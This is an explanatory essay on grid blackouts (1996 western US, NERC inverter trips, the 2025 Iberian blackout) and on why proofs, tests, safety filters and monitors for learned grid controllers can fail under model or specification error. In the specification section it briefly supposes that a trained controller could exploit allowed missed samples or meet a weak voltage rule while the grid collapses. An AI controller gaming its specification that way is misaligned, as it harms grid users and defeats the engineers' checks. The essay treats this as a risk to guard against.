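The match is close, but it does not prove that all five corrections were right. In a published discussion of the paper, three engineers from Powertech Labs report that they also reproduced the growing swings, using a simpler load model without motors. They calculated a damping of 8.1% for the original model, at which each swing would be 60% as large as the last. They concluded that adjusting the stabilisers at three power plants in Southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev and colleagues preferred adding capacitors in the Northwest and objected that a load model fitted to one event may not suit other conditions. That objection applies to some extent to their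 own model, which they had also adjusted to match the same event.

The planning model used in 1996 did not accurately describe how loads, turbines and the direct-current link would respond. Simulated tests, a proof or a safety filter for a new controller would all have used that model, so a controller that kept sending large amounts of power south could have passed all three.

A monitor that calculated damping in real time had a better chance of warning operators, and could have done so almost an hour before the breakup. In the same discussion, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists damping figures calculated from recordings of that day: 8.4% in the morning, 3.7% after a line tripped at 14:52, and 3.5% after the line trip at 15:42. The growing swings began at 15:47. Hauer also writes that an earlier working group had reported nearly all the modelling problems years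 before, with the possible exception of the direct-current link.

After the outage, the western grid's coordinating council required power plants to test their equipment and update the results every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Checking once is not enough because models drift away from the real system as new equipment arrives and small errors add up, as Allen and Kosterev explain in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (2013).

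### Solar and battery plants that tripped unexpectedly

How solar farms and batteries respond to a disturbance depends on the software in their inverters. Since 2016, NERC has investigated a series of events in which these plants suddenly cut their output after ordinary short circuits.

In August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California caused repeated short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power. NERC's report on the event attributes about 700 megawatts of the loss to a measurement error. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage, which led the inverters' software to calculate a frequency below 57 hertz and shut the inverters down at once. The actual frequency never fell below 59.8 hertz.

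Manufacturers changed those settings, but other causes remained. In May 2021, a short circuit at a power plant near Odessa, Texas, led solar farms across a wide area to cut their output by 1,112 megawatts. NERC attributed 389 megawatts of the loss to inverters that lost track of the grid's voltage wave, 269 to inverters that tripped on brief high voltage, 153 to inverters that paused when the voltage moved outside a set range, and 147 to high-voltage protection on circuits inside the plants. In June 2022, another disturbance there cut solar output by 1,711 megawatts. NERC also found similar problems at battery plants in California that spring.

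The models that plant owners had submitted generally did not reproduce these trips. Some had the wrong settings, which better records can fix. But standard stability models track a smoothed voltage, while some inverters trip on spikes shorter than one cycle (a sixtieth of a second), so no choice of settings would make such a model reproduce those trips.

A proof based on these models would therefore have assumed that the solar farms stayed connected, and a filter based on them would have held too little power in reserve. Tests could have found the problem in this case if engineers had applied the distorted voltage of a real short circuit to a real inverter, or to a far more detailed simulation that ran the inverter's actual software.

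A live monitor could not have reacted in time, because the solar inverters shut down within a fraction of a second. Comparing every plant's response with its model after each small disturbance would have been more useful. The 2016 wildfire caused 13 faults on 500-kilovolt lines in one day, and only some of that day's faults led to a significant loss of solar output. Smaller losses like these can reveal that a model is wrong before a larger loss does serious harm.

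### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal involved a voltage failure. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes rather than a single root cause.

In the half hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France damped two episodes of power swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These actions also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Many Spanish solar and wind farms were absorbing reactive power, which lowers the voltage, but they ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed it in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

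Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical power factor, this also removed about 100 megavars (MVAr) of reactive power absorption, so the voltage rose. At 12:32:57, high voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada, removing 355 megawatts of generation and another 165 MVAr of absorption. About 19 seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, followed by 928 megawatts in several regions. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants. By 12:33:21, the lines to France had opened, and the grid collapsed.

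The operators could not respond fast enough. They had connected only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity, which absorbs reactive power, and had to switch the rest by hand. Some reactors were off because operators had disconnected them minutes earlier, when the swings lowered the voltage. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, notes that the number of power plants scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. Bialek (2026), in slides on the blackout, stresses that the voltage rise was not unexpected.

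Commentators also blamed a lack of inertia or too much renewable energy. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects both explanations. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe, but that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade.

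The failed assumption was that generators would stay connected while the transmission voltage was within its permitted range. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Trying to prove that no permitted voltage would disconnect a plant would have exposed this lack of margin in the written rules without simulation.

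The rest of the problem was that many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements, and some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Neither the proof attempt nor a simulator test using the official settings would have exposed this, but checking the actual relays would have.

A safety filter would have needed both the right relay settings and a way to act on the voltage. In the last 38 seconds, only equipment that responds automatically could have helped, such as generators and inverters that control voltage. Without enough of it, the filter would have had no safe action. A monitor could have warned earlier, since significant voltage variations began at about 10:30. But The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the experts criticised the existing real-time monitoring, which identified no risk as the voltage approached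 critical levels.

The final report on the blackout in Spain and Portugal could not explain every disconnection. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that owners of some plants had no fault records, and that some disconnections may be missing from the sequence of events. Engineers correcting their models after the blackout therefore have to guess at part of what happened.

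### A correct proof of the wrong specification

The Granada disconnection also shows how a specification can be wrong even when the model is accurate. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, below even the stricter European limit of 420. But according to Albustami and Taha, many plants have relays that measure the voltage on the other side of a transformer or elsewhere inside the plant.

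Suppose engineers specify that a learned voltage controller must keep the transmission voltage at or below 420 kilovolts, or 1.05 pu. They prove that it always does, using a perfect model. The relay at a solar farm disconnects it at 1.10 pu, measured behind a transformer. The transformer has an adjustable ratio, and somebody set it to 0.95 on a day when the transmission voltage was low. If we ignore the small voltage drop inside the transformer, a transmission voltage of 418 kilovolts gives a relay voltage of

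(418 / 400) / 0.95 = 1.10 pu.

The solar farm disconnects even though the controller has met its specification. The specification should have limited the voltage at the relay. With this ratio, that would mean keeping the transmission voltage below 418 kilovolts, and lower still to leave a margin.

Specifications can also get the timing wrong. Since 2000, Spanish rules had required conventional generators to absorb or supply a set amount of reactive power. Generators passed if they met this requirement in at least 75% of each hour's 12 samples, and the rules did not say how quickly they had to respond. A controller could provably meet this rule while not responding to a sudden rise in voltage for several minutes. Training could also lead a learned controller to exploit the three samples per hour that it is allowed to miss.

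The people involved disagree about whether generators broke the rule or the rule was too weak. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, blames certain generators for not providing the dynamic voltage control that the regulations required. The expert panel found that some generators fell short of the 75% level but did not decide whether they had broken the rules, and ENTSO-E points out that the requirements did not cover dynamic behaviour. Writing a formal specification would have forced the authorities to decide before the blackout exactly what the rule required, though they might still have decided badly.

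Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents has a similar gap. It counts a high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, the voltage was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds, so it did not count as a violation, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The power swings earlier on the day of the blackout broke no criterion either. The scale is meant to be applied after the event, and it did class the blackout at its highest level. But engineers might well copy its thresholds into a controller's specification, and the controller could then satisfy the voltage rule while the grid collapsed.

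The emergency systems that disconnect customers when frequency falls also worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation. When voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further, because lines then carry less power. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants these emergency plans to also cover fast changes in voltage. A correct proof that the old plans met their specification would not have prevented the blackout.

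### Allowing for errors in the model

Engineers can protect a guarantee against model error by proving it for a range of models. In the earlier example of a battery in a small town, the voltage was

v = 1.02 − 0.01 × (d − u),

where d is demand and u is the battery's output, both in megawatts. At the highest demand, 12 megawatts, the battery must supply at least 5 megawatts to keep the voltage at 0.95 pu.

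Now suppose the engineers are less sure of the line and know only that the first number is between 1.00 and 1.03 and the second between 0.008 and 0.012. In the worst case, 1.00 and 0.012, the battery must supply at least 7.8 megawatts. Protecting against model error has raised the required output by more than half, even on days when the original model is exactly right. If the first number could be as low as 0.99, the battery would need to supply 8.7 megawatts. An 8-megawatt battery could not do this, so no controller could be certified.

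Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies here on a small scale. Whether a range can be both true and useful depends on how much the engineers know and how much spare equipment they have. In 1997, for example, western operators cut an operating limit by 150 megawatts for the summer because their model of the direct-current link was inadequate.

Better information can be cheaper than a wider margin. Albustami and Taha propose a method that calculates how close each relay is to disconnecting its plant, using ranges for anything the operator does not know. Suppose the transmission voltage is 1.03 pu, the transformer ratio is between 0.95 and 1.00, other errors add up to 0.02 pu, and the relay acts at some voltage between 1.10 and 1.12 pu. In the worst case, the relay voltage is

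1.03 / 0.95 + 0.02 = 1.104 pu,

which is above the lowest possible setting. The method therefore reports that there is not enough data to call the plant safe. If somebody at the plant reads the transformer's position and finds that the ratio is 0.98, the worst case falls to 1.071 pu. That leaves a margin of nearly 0.03 pu, and nobody has had to change how the grid runs.

The tests of the method used four standard grids and a simulated grid with 2,000 buses that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. Within the period the analysis covered, the method flagged every event that led to a further disconnection and never classified a plant as safe that then disconnected. This is encouraging, but the method was designed after the blackout, and the tests cannot show whether it would catch a mechanism that nobody has seen yet.

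### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor's designers must choose how large a gap between prediction and measurement should raise an alarm. Suppose the prediction error in the town's voltage normally follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.004 pu, and the monitor checks it once a minute, or 525,600 times a year.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per year | Model errors that may go unnoticed |
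|---|---|---|
| 0.012 pu (3 standard deviations) | about 1,400 | up to about 0.012 pu |
| 0.020 pu (5 standard deviations) | about 0.3 | up to about 0.020 pu |

With the lower threshold, the monitor would needlessly switch to the backup controller almost four times a day, which would remove much of the learned controller's benefit. With the higher one, it would miss the earlier example in which the model predicted 0.970 pu and the meter read 0.955 pu. The certificate would then need a margin of at least 0.020 pu to cover the errors that the monitor ignores, so monitoring reduces the margin but does not eliminate it.

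The monitor could instead wait for two readings in a row above 0.012 pu, which would delay the alarm by a minute. If the errors were independent, this would cause only about four false alarms a year. Real errors often last several minutes, so there would probably be more.

A delay of a minute is acceptable only if the backup can still prevent harm. In 1996, operators had almost an hour between the first clear drop in damping and the growing swings. In Spain, the next large loss came 19 seconds after the one near Granada, too soon for anyone to switch a reactor by hand. Near Odessa, operators had no time to respond to the inverters. For failures that fast, the backup has to be automatic and already running, or the operator has to hold enough reserve to survive the failure.

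Some assumptions also can't be checked until the grid is disturbed. Meter readings from normal operation, for example, don't show how air conditioners will respond to a fall in voltage. After 1996, the Bonneville Power Administration started a project to test the grid by disturbing it deliberately. An operator made a small, sudden change to the power on the direct-current link, and a computer calculated from the response how well the grid damped swings. Such tests disturb the grid slightly and show only how it responds to small changes.

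In the minute before the Iberian collapse, 208 megawatts of small wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected, and investigators do not know why. Demand on local networks also appeared to rise by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar panels had switched off. Neither transmission operators nor local network companies could observe or control most of these panels. Until they can, a guarantee for a learned voltage controller would have to assume that any of the panels might disconnect at the worst moment, and the operator would have to keep enough fast voltage control available to compensate.
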